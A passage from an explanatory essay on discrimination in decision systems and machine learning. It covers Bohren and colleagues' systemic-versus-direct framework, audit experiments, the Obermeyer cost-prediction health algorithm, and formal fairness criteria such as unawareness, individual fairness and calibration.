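Discrimination elsewhere can damage the evidence about a person or reduce the person's actual ability. Bohren and colleagues call the first source informational and the second technological. The college's refusals are technological, because they left the 200 people less able to do the job. If those people had learned the work somewhere else and lacked only the certificate that the model checks for, the source would be informational. The model might still select 56% of group B's apt applicants, but all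 500 of them would be qualified, so a comparison of true positive rates would show the 24-point gap. The same comparison does not show the gap in the technological case.

Informational discrimination takes two forms. In signal inflation, one group's evidence looks better than it should relative to the other's. For instance, Black defendants are less likely to have a clean criminal record than white defendants who pose the same risk of misconduct before trial, partly because police stop and charge Black people more often. A judge who knows this can correct for it, though that means treating people with the same record differently by race.

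In differential screening, the evidence about one group is noisier. Reinterpreting that evidence can't supply the missing information, so the decision-maker has to collect more. The test in the Phelps model is an example if it is noisier for group B because its developers left that group out of their trials. Employers in the model required a score of 70 from group A and 80 from group B. Among people whose true skill is 80, they would hire 84% of group A and 50% of group B. If they required 70 from everyone, they would still hire only 72% of group B, because the noise makes more of its able members score below 70. Of the 34-point gap, 12 points are therefore systemic and 22 direct. The noise has the opposite effect on weak applicants. Among people whose true skill is 50, a common pass mark of 70 would let in 12% of group B and 2% of group A.

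Bohren and colleagues observed a similar pattern in an online experiment. Recruiters saw how workers had done on a first task and hired men 28 percentage points more often than women, although the men had not done better. Hiring managers then saw a worker's result only if a recruiter had hired that worker. Among high performers, managers hired men 24 points more often, and 9 of those points came from the missing results. Among low performers, the missing results appeared to help women slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant.

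The technological source also includes people's responses to discrimination they expect, as when members of group B forgo training in the Coate and Loury model. Temporary measures may have lasting effects where the problem is lost skill. Bohren and colleagues cite research by De Sousa and Niederle on French chess, which found that women across the country played better after a rule required teams to include a minimum number of women, presumably because clubs then had a reason to develop female players.

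The same group difference can lead to both statistical and systemic discrimination. An employer that knows group B has had less training may read an application from group B more skeptically than the same application from another group. This is statistical discrimination, and it works through the employer's rule. The lack of training also makes group B's applications weaker, which is systemic discrimination and works through the inputs to that rule. Unlike statistical discrimination, systemic discrimination cannot come from the employer's mistaken beliefs about a group, because only real differences in skill and evidence produce it.

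### The iterated audit and two rounds of hiring

Researchers usually measure direct discrimination with matched applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex. Bohren and colleagues extend this method into an "iterated audit", which measures direct discrimination in each decision it covers and how the result of an earlier decision changes a later one.

Adding up the direct gaps would not be enough. A small racial gap in awarding internships could matter a great deal if employers rarely hire anyone without an internship, while a large gap could matter little if employers knew about it and put less weight on internships when judging the group that had been denied them.

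In their first field experiment, in the October 2024 version of the paper, they applied for entry-level sales jobs at large US automotive companies, using résumés of invented high school graduates with names typical of Black or white applicants. Half of the résumés listed a previous job in the same trade. They measured whether the company called back.

| Callback rate | White names | Black names | Gap |
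|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| With experience | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

After adjustment for differences between cities, the gap among inexperienced applicants was 13 points. Experience seems to protect Black applicants from much of the discrimination, but they have a harder time getting experience. The evidence for the protective effect is weaker than it appears from the table. With the city adjustment, experience narrowed the gap by about 8 points (standard error 4.4), just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

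The researchers asked 107 hiring managers in the industry how often a callback leads to an offer. Their answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it, with no significant difference by race. The researchers also counted local vacancies and found eight in the median area. By a rough calculation, if everyone applies for eight first jobs and the results are independent, about 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants get one. With a single vacancy the figures would be 14% and 7%, and with fifty nearly everyone would find work. The racial gap in experience, and so the systemic discrimination in the next round, is greatest in areas with a moderate number of jobs.

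At the median number of vacancies, Bohren and colleagues estimate that about half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic. A conventional study of second-round applications would have missed that half. The share depends on the order of the decomposition. If we continue the rough calculation with eight applications in the second round, white applicants are about 20 percentage points more likely to find a job. Around 9 of those points are systemic if everyone faces Black applicants' rates, which is close to the published share. Only 4 are systemic if everyone faces white applicants' rates, because experience makes less difference to a white applicant's prospects.

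### Recommendation letters

The second field experiment used a simpler design, because nobody can list every way in which two recommendation letters differ. The researchers wrote résumés for technical jobs and used ChatGPT to write recommendation letters from them, changing only whether the name was male or female. The letters for men were more formal and positive, and described the candidate more as someone who takes initiative. Then 296 hiring managers each rated four candidates, saying how likely they would be to move each one forward and what hourly wage they would expect to pay. The managers had an incentive to answer honestly, because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real job seekers.

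| Set | Name on the application | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | Written for a man |
| B | Female | Written for a man, with name and pronouns changed |
| C | Female | Written for a woman |

Comparing A with C gives total discrimination. Managers assigned men with men's letters a wage 21% higher than women with women's letters, and rated them more likely to advance. Comparing A with B isolates direct discrimination. These gaps were small and not statistically significant, and the wage gap slightly favored women. B and C differ only in the letter, and the gap between them accounts for nearly all of the total disparity. Standard measures of language, such as how often a letter mentioned ability or leadership, explained very little of the difference in ratings, so an analyst who relied on them might have concluded that the letters were harmless.

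The experiment shows that a letter can carry a disparity into a decision made by someone who does not discriminate directly, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in practice. The researchers began with one letter for each of four invented candidates, confirmed that the letters showed the gender differences known from earlier work, and then asked ChatGPT for more in the same style. The 21% therefore rests on a few original letters chosen in part because they contained the bias. *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found a related difference in real references for academic economists, where women received fewer letters stressing ability and more stressing hard work.

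Systemic discrimination is not always the larger part of a disparity. Bohren and colleagues mention two later studies that used the framework. Zivin and Singer attribute 75% of a racial disparity in home values to systemic discrimination, while Lodermeier finds that a large racial disparity in eviction filings was probably due to direct discrimination.

### Who decides which decisions count?

The choice of included decisions is partly a value judgement. The trainee model has a gap of 0, 12 or 24 points depending on that choice, so somebody who wants a particular answer can pick the reference qualification that produces it. Bohren and colleagues accept that researchers have to choose, and ask only that they make the choice explicit. Their best argument is that researchers who run conventional studies make the same choice without saying so. Comparing people with identical applications means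 taking everything on the application as given. The business school Chicago Booth recounts how the journalist Michael Hobbes mocked two lending studies that controlled for credit scores, saying in effect that racism disappears once you remove the influence of every other racist system. His criticism is a little unfair to the studies, which could still show whether lenders treated similar applicants differently, but it is reasonable against anyone who cites them as proof that borrowers face no discrimination.

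Being explicit does not settle the hard cases. Suppose a woman chooses a job with flexible hours, or doesn't ask for a raise, and has a weaker record as a result. The resulting gap counts as systemic discrimination only if the researcher includes those choices in the system, on the grounds that upbringing and social pressure shaped them. Bohren and colleagues call this an open debate, and data on hiring cannot resolve it. The purpose of the comparison can narrow the options, though. The Court in Griggs looked at ability to do the job because that was what the employer could legitimately care about. Aptitude at the end of school is a better reference for a government that wants to know whether the whole route into a trade is fair.

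A more radical objection is that such a gap need not be unjust. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that missing out on one benefit is no injustice if benefits and burdens are justly distributed overall, and that justice concerns individuals while indirect discrimination concerns group averages. He adds that such gaps could be unjust in themselves only if strict equality were the right standard, which faces the "leveling down" objection. The employer in the trainee example could close the 24-point gap by rejecting another 120 capable people from group A. Both groups would then have a 56% selection rate, but nobody in group B would be better off.

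This is a good reason not to treat a closed gap as a goal in itself, but it is a weaker answer to someone who objects to how the gap arose. Each of the 200 people the college turned away has a complaint that does not depend on any average. The overall distribution may be just in some imaginable society, but that would not help Duke Power's workers, who had faced discrimination in both school and work.

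### Is the employer responsible for the college?

The employer can say that any complaint the 200 have is against the college, since the employer did not refuse anyone training and judges every application by the same standard. Deborah Hellman answers that the employer is responsible for what it does with the results of the college's decision. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that an actor compounds an injustice if it takes the injustice or its immediate effects as its reason for acting and thereby makes the harm worse, and that this is a moral reason against the action.

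Hellman's clearest case is a life insurer that charges a woman more because she is a victim of domestic abuse and therefore more likely to die. The price may be accurate, but the abuse now costs her money as well. In a less clear case, an employer rejects Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school never taught her. The employer's reason is her lack of skill, not the school's funding. Hellman grants that the employer bears less responsibility than the state, but maintains that it bears some, because it chose its hiring criteria knowing that schooling was unequal.

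Other considerations can outweigh the duty. Hellman allows that it may make a difference only for applicants whose skills fall just short. On this reading, the duty requires little of the trainee employer if the 200 would do the job badly and the employer cannot train them. It requires much more of an employer like Duke Power, whose rule shut out people who could already do the work, because such an employer would lose almost nothing by dropping the rule. The duty seems strongest where the discrimination is informational, and where the employer could supply the missing training cheaply.

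In practice, an employer often cannot tell why an applicant lacks a qualification. The 200 people whom the college refused look the same in the data as 500 others in group B who never had the aptitude. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the more likely an action is to compound an injustice, the stronger the reason against it. Changing the inputs may not help either. She imagines a lender that stops using income, because employers have discriminated against Black applicants like Darnell, and has a machine-learning system find other predictors. The system selects credit history, health and marital status, but low pay and discrimination may have affected all of these too.

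Acting alone can also be costly. An insurer that charged abuse victims the ordinary price would have to raise everyone else's price a little, and could lose customers to rivals that had not raised theirs. Hellman concludes that insurers may be able to do the right thing only if a law binds them all, and many US states have passed such a law.

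## Telling the two apart in a real system

An analyst who finds a gap between groups must determine which kind of discrimination, if any, produced it. This is harder because people who write about machine learning use "systemic" and "statistical" in several senses. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) lists the two as separate types of discrimination. It uses "statistical discrimination" as economists do, but uses "systemic discrimination" for policies, customs or behavior within an organization that may perpetuate discrimination. One of its examples is a restaurant that lets customers' requests determine which employees work where. If the restaurant moves a waiter because of the waiter's ethnicity, economists would call that direct discrimination, even if the practice is customary.

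*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes systemic bias from "statistical and computational" bias. In the report, systemic bias comes from institutions whose procedures favor some groups, with or without prejudice. Statistical and computational bias is a kind of error, as when a sample does not represent the population or an algorithm fits the data badly. An employer that judges applicants by perfectly accurate group averages is a standard example of statistical discrimination, but it has no statistical bias in this sense.

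Other writers define systemic discrimination differently. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) uses "structural discrimination" as another name for indirect discrimination, and *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) also classes systemic patterns as indirect discrimination. *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024) uses "systemic" only for mechanisms that amplify an existing injustice. The trainee model might not meet that definition, since the college refused 40% of group B's able applicants and the gap had shrunk to 24 points by the time the employer chose.

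Because of these differences, developers can meet a requirement without fixing the problem it was meant to address. Suppose a company asks for a hiring model "free from statistical bias" because it doesn't want the model to judge women by the average woman. The developers follow the NIST usage, collect a larger and more representative sample, and confirm that the model's estimates are accurate. In Patty and Penn's example, where the test was less reliable for women, such a model would pass this check and still reject every woman. A requirement to remove "systemic bias" can fail in a similar way. If developers understand the term as Mehrabi and colleagues do, they might review their own company's customs, find nothing wrong, and never ask what happened to the applicants at college.

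### Four combinations

Statistical and systemic discrimination can occur separately or together.

| | No systemic discrimination | Systemic discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| No statistical discrimination | A lottery for training places that anyone can enter | A hiring model that does not use race but rejects people with criminal records, where police charge Black people more often for the same conduct |
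| Statistical discrimination | A pricing model that charges men more for car insurance because men cause more accidents on average | The trainee employer's model, if it also marked down everyone in group B because fewer of them had taken the preparatory course |

The criminal records example comes from Bohren and colleagues. The insurance example counts as statistical rather than systemic discrimination only if the difference in accidents between men and women is real and does not itself come from discrimination. If police tended to blame the man when a man and a woman collided, the insurer's records, and therefore its prices, would reflect that bias.

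*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) discusses the lottery as an extreme way to be fair. A lottery gives every group the same chance, including combinations such as older women of one religion, because nothing about a person affects the result. But it also ignores qualifications. The trainee employer's model selected 880 people, 640 of them qualified. A lottery for the same number of jobs would select about 352 qualified people.

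### Deleting the protected attribute and putting it back

Lam draws causal graphs, in which arrows show what affects what. Group membership can affect a decision through a direct arrow, when the model takes it as an input. It can also affect the decision through a longer path, if it affects people's qualifications, which affect the recorded data, which affect the decision. Removing group membership from the model's inputs removes the direct arrow but leaves the longer path intact.

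Suppose an employer promotes people whose supervisors rate them at 70 or more. Skill has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The ratings match skill exactly in group A, but supervisors rate everyone in group B 10 points too low. The employer also wrongly believes that people in group B are less skilled, and has been subtracting another 5 points from their ratings.

| What the employer does with group membership | Skill needed in group B | Group A promoted | Group B promoted |
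|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 5 points from group B | 85 | 50% | 7% |
| Ignores it | 80 | 50% | 16% |
| Adds 10 points to group B | 70 | 50% | 50% |

Deleting group membership ends the employer's own discrimination and raises group B's promotion rate from 7% to 16%. The remaining gap of 34 percentage points comes from the supervisors' ratings. To close it, the employer has to know each person's group, because a rating of 65 means a skill of 65 in group A and 75 in group B.

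A model could learn to add the 10 points if its developers trained it on results that the supervisors did not influence, such as sales. It would not learn this correction if the developers trained it to predict the same supervisors' next ratings, because this year's ratings predict next year's equally well in both groups.

Such a correction treats people with the same rating differently. Žliobaitė proposes a "twin test", in which two people who differ only in a protected characteristic should get the same prediction. The correction fails this test if twins are defined as people with equal ratings, but passes if they are defined as people with equal skill. Žliobaitė concludes that developers should use the protected attribute during training, since otherwise they can avoid indirect discrimination only by luck, but that the model should not use it when making decisions. That seems a reasonable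 compromise for a model with many inputs, but it would not help here, where the rating is the only input.

The correction also works only if the ratings are wrong. If group B's lower ratings were accurate, perhaps because its members had received less training, the extra 10 points would promote people who could not do the job. Lam gives the example of a lender that approves a minority borrower who is not creditworthy and then defaults.

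Systemic discrimination can account for a large part of a gap in real data. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) applies the framework of Bohren and colleagues to earnings. It estimates that Black people earn $2,230 a year less than others with the same background characteristics, and $3,740 less in total. Employers who ignored race when they set pay could remove at most the $2,230. The other $1,510, about 40% of the total, reflects differences in factors such as access to education and employment. The $2,230 is not necessarily statistical discrimination, since distaste for Black workers would produce the same figure.

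### The algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They use commercial software to find suitable patients, and by industry estimates such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had its inputs, its predictions and the outcome it was built to predict, data that outside researchers can rarely get.

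The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm produced a risk score from each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

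Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients identified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

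The gap came from the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The program was meant for patients with the greatest need, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. It did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. But Black patients incurred $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate their need.

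To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
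| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share. When the researchers told the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost, still without using race, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

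Doctors' judgment had corrected much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

### Which kind was it?

The answer depends on whether the algorithm should have been predicting cost or need. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, so there is almost no disparity to explain if cost is the true label. But if the true label is need, the algorithm passed over Black patients in favor of white patients who were no sicker.

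With need as the label, most of the gap looks systemic. The algorithm did not have race as an input, and the difference in spending arose in earlier dealings between patients and the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poor transport, lack of time for appointments because of work or childcare, discrimination by doctors, and mistrust of medicine. Only the part of the gap that traces back to discrimination counts as systemic discrimination, and they do not say how large it is. Some statistical discrimination through proxies is also possible, because any input correlated with race would have helped predict lower spending.

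But the developers cannot blame the health system alone. In the trainee example, the college's refusals left people less able to do the job, and the employer could not have changed that by choosing a different label. The Black patients still needed care, and the developers could have chosen a label that reflected that need. They had some reason to choose cost, since the whole industry used it and the program aimed partly to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, which is a better argument for predicting avoidable cost.

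A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones. Patients who seldom see a doctor will look healthier than they are, so the count may understate the gap. Laboratory results and vital signs supported the main finding. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

Labels cause the same problem in other systems. Police records include only the crimes that police notice, and supervisors' ratings reflect their prejudices. Schwartz and colleagues list this kind of measurement bias under statistical and computational bias. One analyst could therefore call the health algorithm a case of "statistical bias", another could call it "systemic discrimination", and both would be right.

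### Two assumptions about what data show

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the construct space, the traits on which a decision-maker would ideally base a decision, from the observed space, the measurements it actually has. A college might care about perseverance but have only a survey that asks applicants how persevering they are. Because nobody can observe the construct space directly, a claim that a decision is fair requires an assumption about it.

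One assumption is "what you see is what you get". If d(p, q) is the true difference between two people and d′(p, q) is the difference between their measurements, it holds that

|d(p, q) − d′(p, q)| ≤ ε

for every pair of people, where ε is some small number. People who look alike on paper really are alike. The other assumption is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the true trait, whatever the measurements show.

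Each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the measurements are accurate, a decision-maker should treat people with similar measurements similarly, and forcing equal results across groups would be unfair to the better-qualified people it displaced. If the groups are really equal and the measurements are biased, the decision-maker should aim for equal results, and treating people with similar measurements similarly would discriminate. Friedler and colleagues also prove that a yes-or-no decision can't be perfectly fair to individuals even with accurate measurements, because two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

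The data alone cannot show which assumption is true. Suppose group A averages 60 on a test and group B averages 50. The test may be accurate, with the groups differing by 10 points in skill. The groups may instead be equally skilled, with the test taking 10 points off everyone in group B. Or half of the gap could be real and half could come from the test, which fits neither assumption. All three possibilities produce the same scores, so testing more people would not help.

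Data on later outcomes would help only if those outcomes were free of the same bias. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) concludes that the available data usually cannot fully settle whether recorded outcomes match reality. The paper's example of a misleading measure is the h-index, which rates researchers by their publications and citations. The paper considers this index strongly biased by gender.

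*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticizes the framework for defining non-discrimination by comparing knowable decisions with unknowable constructs. This is a serious problem for measuring non-discrimination directly, but "unknowable" is too strong where a second, better measurement exists. Blood pressure, for example, is an imperfect measure of health, but a better one than a hospital bill. Friedler and colleagues cite similar evidence that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American students. Such findings are a reason not to take the scores at face value, but they don't show that the groups are equal.

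People can also adopt "we're all equal" as a policy because they think a decision should disregard differences that people could not control. Much then depends on when in life the comparison starts, and choosing that point is the same as choosing a reference qualification. In the trainee example, the counts of 500 and 300 qualified applicants are accurate, and the two groups had equal aptitude when they left school, so both assumptions are true of the same people, one about their present skill and the other about their earlier aptitude.

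### Questions for placing a disparity

Patty and Penn describe a real disparity that shows how an analyst might proceed. The news organization ProPublica found that in 2020, Chicago's traffic cameras led to tickets for households in majority-Black ZIP codes at more than three times the rate in majority-white areas. The analyst can ask:

1. *Would the decision change if only the person's group changed?* If so, there is direct discrimination, whether statistical or from distaste. Patty and Penn see little reason to suspect that the cameras distinguish drivers by race.
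2. *Do any inputs matter only because they reveal the group?* A warning sign is an input that improves predictions for the population as a whole but not within either group. A camera that compares a car's speed with the limit has no such input.
3. *What does the recorded outcome measure, and does it mean the same thing in each group?* A ticket records speeding, while the city's stated concern is deaths. If some neighborhoods have lower limits on equally safe roads, a ticket there indicates less danger.
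4. *Which earlier decisions shaped the inputs, and did any of them discriminate?* Patty and Penn think the gap may be due to speed limits and driving conditions that differ between Black and white areas. It is systemic discrimination if those differences go back to discriminatory planning.
5. *Who counts as equally placed?* Among drivers who exceed the same limit by the same amount, there may be no gap. Among people who would drive equally carefully on the same road, there may be a large one.

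Whether Chicago should remove the cameras also depends on how they affect traffic deaths. Black Chicagoans were twice as likely as white Chicagoans to die in a traffic accident in 2017. If the cameras slow drivers down, removing them could widen that gap even if it narrows the gap in tickets.

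## Criteria for equal treatment within one decision

An analyst can use the criteria in this section to confirm or rule out that a model treats groups differently. The criteria apply to people as they are when the model receives their data, regardless of what happened to them earlier, so they suit tests for statistical discrimination. A system can meet them and still pass on a disadvantage that began at school or in an earlier job.

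### Unawareness

A model satisfies unawareness if the protected attribute is not among its inputs. The decision is then f(x) rather than f(x, g), where *x* is the person's other inputs and *g* is their group. Anyone with the list of inputs can check this. An employer that adds or subtracts points for group membership violates the criterion.

A model that cannot see a protected attribute can still discriminate through proxies. In the version of Patty and Penn's hiring example with a hundred proxies, an employer whose model could not see gender still rejected most of the women who passed its test. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this discrimination through redundant encoding. They cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual orientation of his male friends on Facebook. Deleting the entry on his own profile would not have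 hidden his orientation. Developers may not know that such an encoding exists, or may lack the data to look for one. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, imagine a team that removes gender and nationality from a hiring system, then realizes it can't tell whether the system discriminates by religion because the team never asked applicants about theirs.

Critics also say that unawareness makes predictions worse for everyone. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) defend it against this charge, especially for logistic regression. This common method adds weighted inputs into a total, *z*, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If group membership is an input, it shifts the total by the same amount for every member, but this changes probabilities most near one half. A shift that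 raises a probability from 90% to 95% would raise another from 50% to 68%. With a threshold of one half, a modest difference between the groups can therefore change many decisions.

In an example using census data from New York, a model predicted from education and sex whether someone earned at least $50,000. It required a master's degree before it predicted a high income for a woman, but only an associate's degree for a man. Removing sex as an input lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 69.9% and considerably narrowed the gap between men and women. In tests on three datasets with more inputs, removing the protected attribute never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%, while the gap in selection rates usually fell by between 15% and 80%. The loss of accuracy is small because most of the decisions that change concern people near the threshold, for whom either prediction is almost equally likely to be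 right.

Höltgen and Oliver's practical example is an algorithm that Austria's employment service planned to use to decide which job seekers could get costly training. It lowered women's scores, and lowered them further for care obligations, which it recorded only for women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the group with the worst prospects, who would not get this training. Defenders said it reflected real chances in the labor market. Höltgen and Oliver could not get the Austrian data, so they built similar models from Swiss records. One model excluded 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men when it used gender, and 6.1% and 4.5% when it did not. Without gender, its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person who finds work above a random person who doesn't, fell only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.697.

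These results are good evidence against the claim that a model must use gender to be accurate. Höltgen and Oliver acknowledge that the results don't show that a blind model is fair. They recommend building a model with the protected attribute and one without it, and asking for a clear justification before using the attribute.

### Changing only the protected attribute

The attribute-change criterion requires that altering the protected attribute, and nothing else, never alters the decision:

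f(x, A) = f(x, B) for every x.

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, measure "causal discrimination" by the share of inputs for which changing only a protected characteristic alters the output. The tester compares the two outputs and doesn't need to know the right decision. This test can reveal discrimination that group averages miss. In one of their examples, a lender approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but many purple applicants with large savings are rejected and would be approved if they were green.

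Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, applied the criterion to a model trained on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, with gender among the inputs. Switching the gender of married and divorced applicants changed the prediction for 8.8% of them.

The employer in the Phelps model fails this criterion. Its estimate of skill includes the group mean, so a test score of 70 becomes 65 for group A and 60 for group B. If the employer hires anyone it rates at 65 or more, changing an applicant's group changes the decision for everyone who scores between 70 and 80. That is about 11% of applicants if the groups are of equal size and skill has a standard deviation of 10 in each. The employer's group averages are correct, but the criterion forbids using group membership even when the resulting estimates are accurate.

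A model that is blind to gender always passes a test that changes only gender. Verma and Rubin retrained their model without gender, found that switching gender changed no predictions, and concluded that no other input was acting as a proxy. That doesn't follow, because the switch left any proxy unchanged. Patty and Penn's blind employer would get the same result.

The measured share also depends on which inputs the tester tries. Galhotra and colleagues point out that a bank may care only about applications like those of its own customers. A model that changes its decision only for teenagers with large fortunes might fail the test on many possible applications but almost no real ones.

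### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They assume a distance, d(x, y), that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and use it to limit the difference in their treatment:

D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y).

D is the difference between the two outputs, and L is a constant, set to 1 in the original paper. Because a yes-or-no decision changes abruptly at the threshold, f gives each person a probability of selection instead. With L = 1, if two applicants are 0.1 apart, their probabilities of selection may differ by at most ten percentage points.

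Unlike the attribute-change criterion, this criterion can detect the use of proxies. If the distance depends only on test results, two applicants with the same result are at distance zero and must have the same chance of being selected, however different their browsing histories. Patty and Penn's blind employer would fail this criterion. A lottery would meet it under any distance measure, since everyone has the same chance.

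Individual fairness can forbid statistical discrimination or require it, depending on the distance used to compare applicants, so the difficulty is who sets that distance. In the Phelps model, if the distance compares test scores, an applicant from group A and one from group B who both score 70 are identical, and the employer must treat them alike. If the distance compares expected skill, the applicant from group A is identical to someone from group B who scores 80, and an employer that treated equal scores equally would violate the criterion.

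Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions Ilvento's proposal to bring in a human arbiter. An arbiter may make judgements of similarity more consistent, but people who disagree about similarity will probably disagree about the arbiter too.

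Verma and Rubin's results depended heavily on how they defined the distance between loan applicants. In one test, the distance was the difference in two applicants' ages divided by 56 years, the largest difference in the data. When they changed applicants' ages by five years, the model broke the limit for none of them, and when they changed ages by 25 years, it did so for 6.7%. With a distance of zero between people who differed only in gender, the same model broke the limit for 8.8%. Using the age-based distance also means accepting age as a good reason to treat borrowers differently, although age is a protected characteristic under US lending law.

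Even if people agreed on a distance, the criterion would be hard to ensure in practice because it covers every pair of people. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method that works from a sample can guarantee it for all pairs, and explores weaker guarantees.

### Conditional parity

Conditional parity requires equal selection rates among people who match on a list of features that the writers of the requirement accept as legitimate. If *e* stands for the values of those features, then

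P(selected | e, A) = P(selected | e, B) for every e.

The criterion compares overall selection rates if the list is empty, and comes close to the attribute-change criterion if the list contains every input except the protected attribute. A list between these extremes can detect proxies for the protected attribute. For example, if the list contains only the test result, Patty and Penn's blind employer fails the criterion because it hires 16% of the women who pass the test and 84% of the men who pass.

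In Verma and Rubin's data, the model predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women. When they controlled for loan size, credit history, employment and age, the rates were 46% for men and 49% for women, which they considered close enough to pass. Both rates are far below the overall ones, so they presumably describe only one kind of applicant, and a full check would have to cover every kind. If each of the four features had five levels, there would be 625 combinations for only 1,000 applicants, so most comparisons would rest on one or two people. Broader categories would give large enough groups to compare but could hide differences within them.

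The criterion misses any disadvantage that works through a feature on the list. Duke Power gave Black and white workers with diplomas the same right to transfer, so its rule would pass if diplomas were on the list. The rule would probably fail if the list instead included the ability to do the work.

### Calibration by group

A score is calibrated by group if it corresponds to the same real frequency of the predicted trait in every group. The stricter version also requires that frequency to equal the score:

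P(Y = 1 | score = v, A) = P(Y = 1 | score = v, B) = v.

If a model gives a thousand women and a thousand men a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 700 of the women and 700 of the men should repay it.

Accurate statistical discrimination satisfies this criterion. The Phelps employer predicts a level of skill instead of a probability, and the people it rates at 65 have an average skill of 65 in both groups. If the employer wrongly believes that group B's mean is 40 instead of 50, it rates everyone in group B five points too low, and a calibration check would reveal the error.

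A score can still be calibrated if it depends only on a person's group. In the trainee example, a model could give all applicants from group A a score of 50% and all applicants from group B a score of 30%, which are the base rates of the two groups. With a threshold of 40%, the employer would select everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so a 20-point gap in base rates would become a 100-point gap in selection rates. Höltgen and Oliver use this kind of effect to criticize the common assumption that a calibrated model merely reproduces the disparities in its data.

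Calibration also depends on the recorded outcome. The health algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients but underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

The criteria can give conflicting results for the same job. In Patty and Penn's example, 80% of the men who pass an employer's test are qualified, compared with 60% of the women who pass.

| What the model uses | Passes attribute change | Equal hiring rates given the test result | Calibrated by gender |
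|---|---|---|---|
| Test result and gender, with accurate figures | Yes for nobody who passes the test | No | Yes |
| Test result and gender, underestimating women who pass | Yes for nobody who passes the test | No | No |
| Test result and 100 proxies for gender | Yes | No | No |
| Test result only | Yes | Yes | No |

When gender is an input, the employer hires every man who passes the test and no women, so switching gender reverses the decision for everyone who passes. The only calibrated model in the table uses gender as an input. The model that uses only the test result gives everyone who passes a score of 70%, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. The employer gains 1 unit from a qualified worker and loses 2 from an unqualified one, so it loses an average of 0.2 units for each woman it hires using this model. Unless a better test is available, someone writing a requirement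 for this employer has to decide whether treating equal test results equally is worth that loss.

### Searching for hidden dependence on group

When a system has hundreds of inputs, nobody can inspect each one for proxies or compare people who match on all of them. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), includes two statistical methods for this situation.

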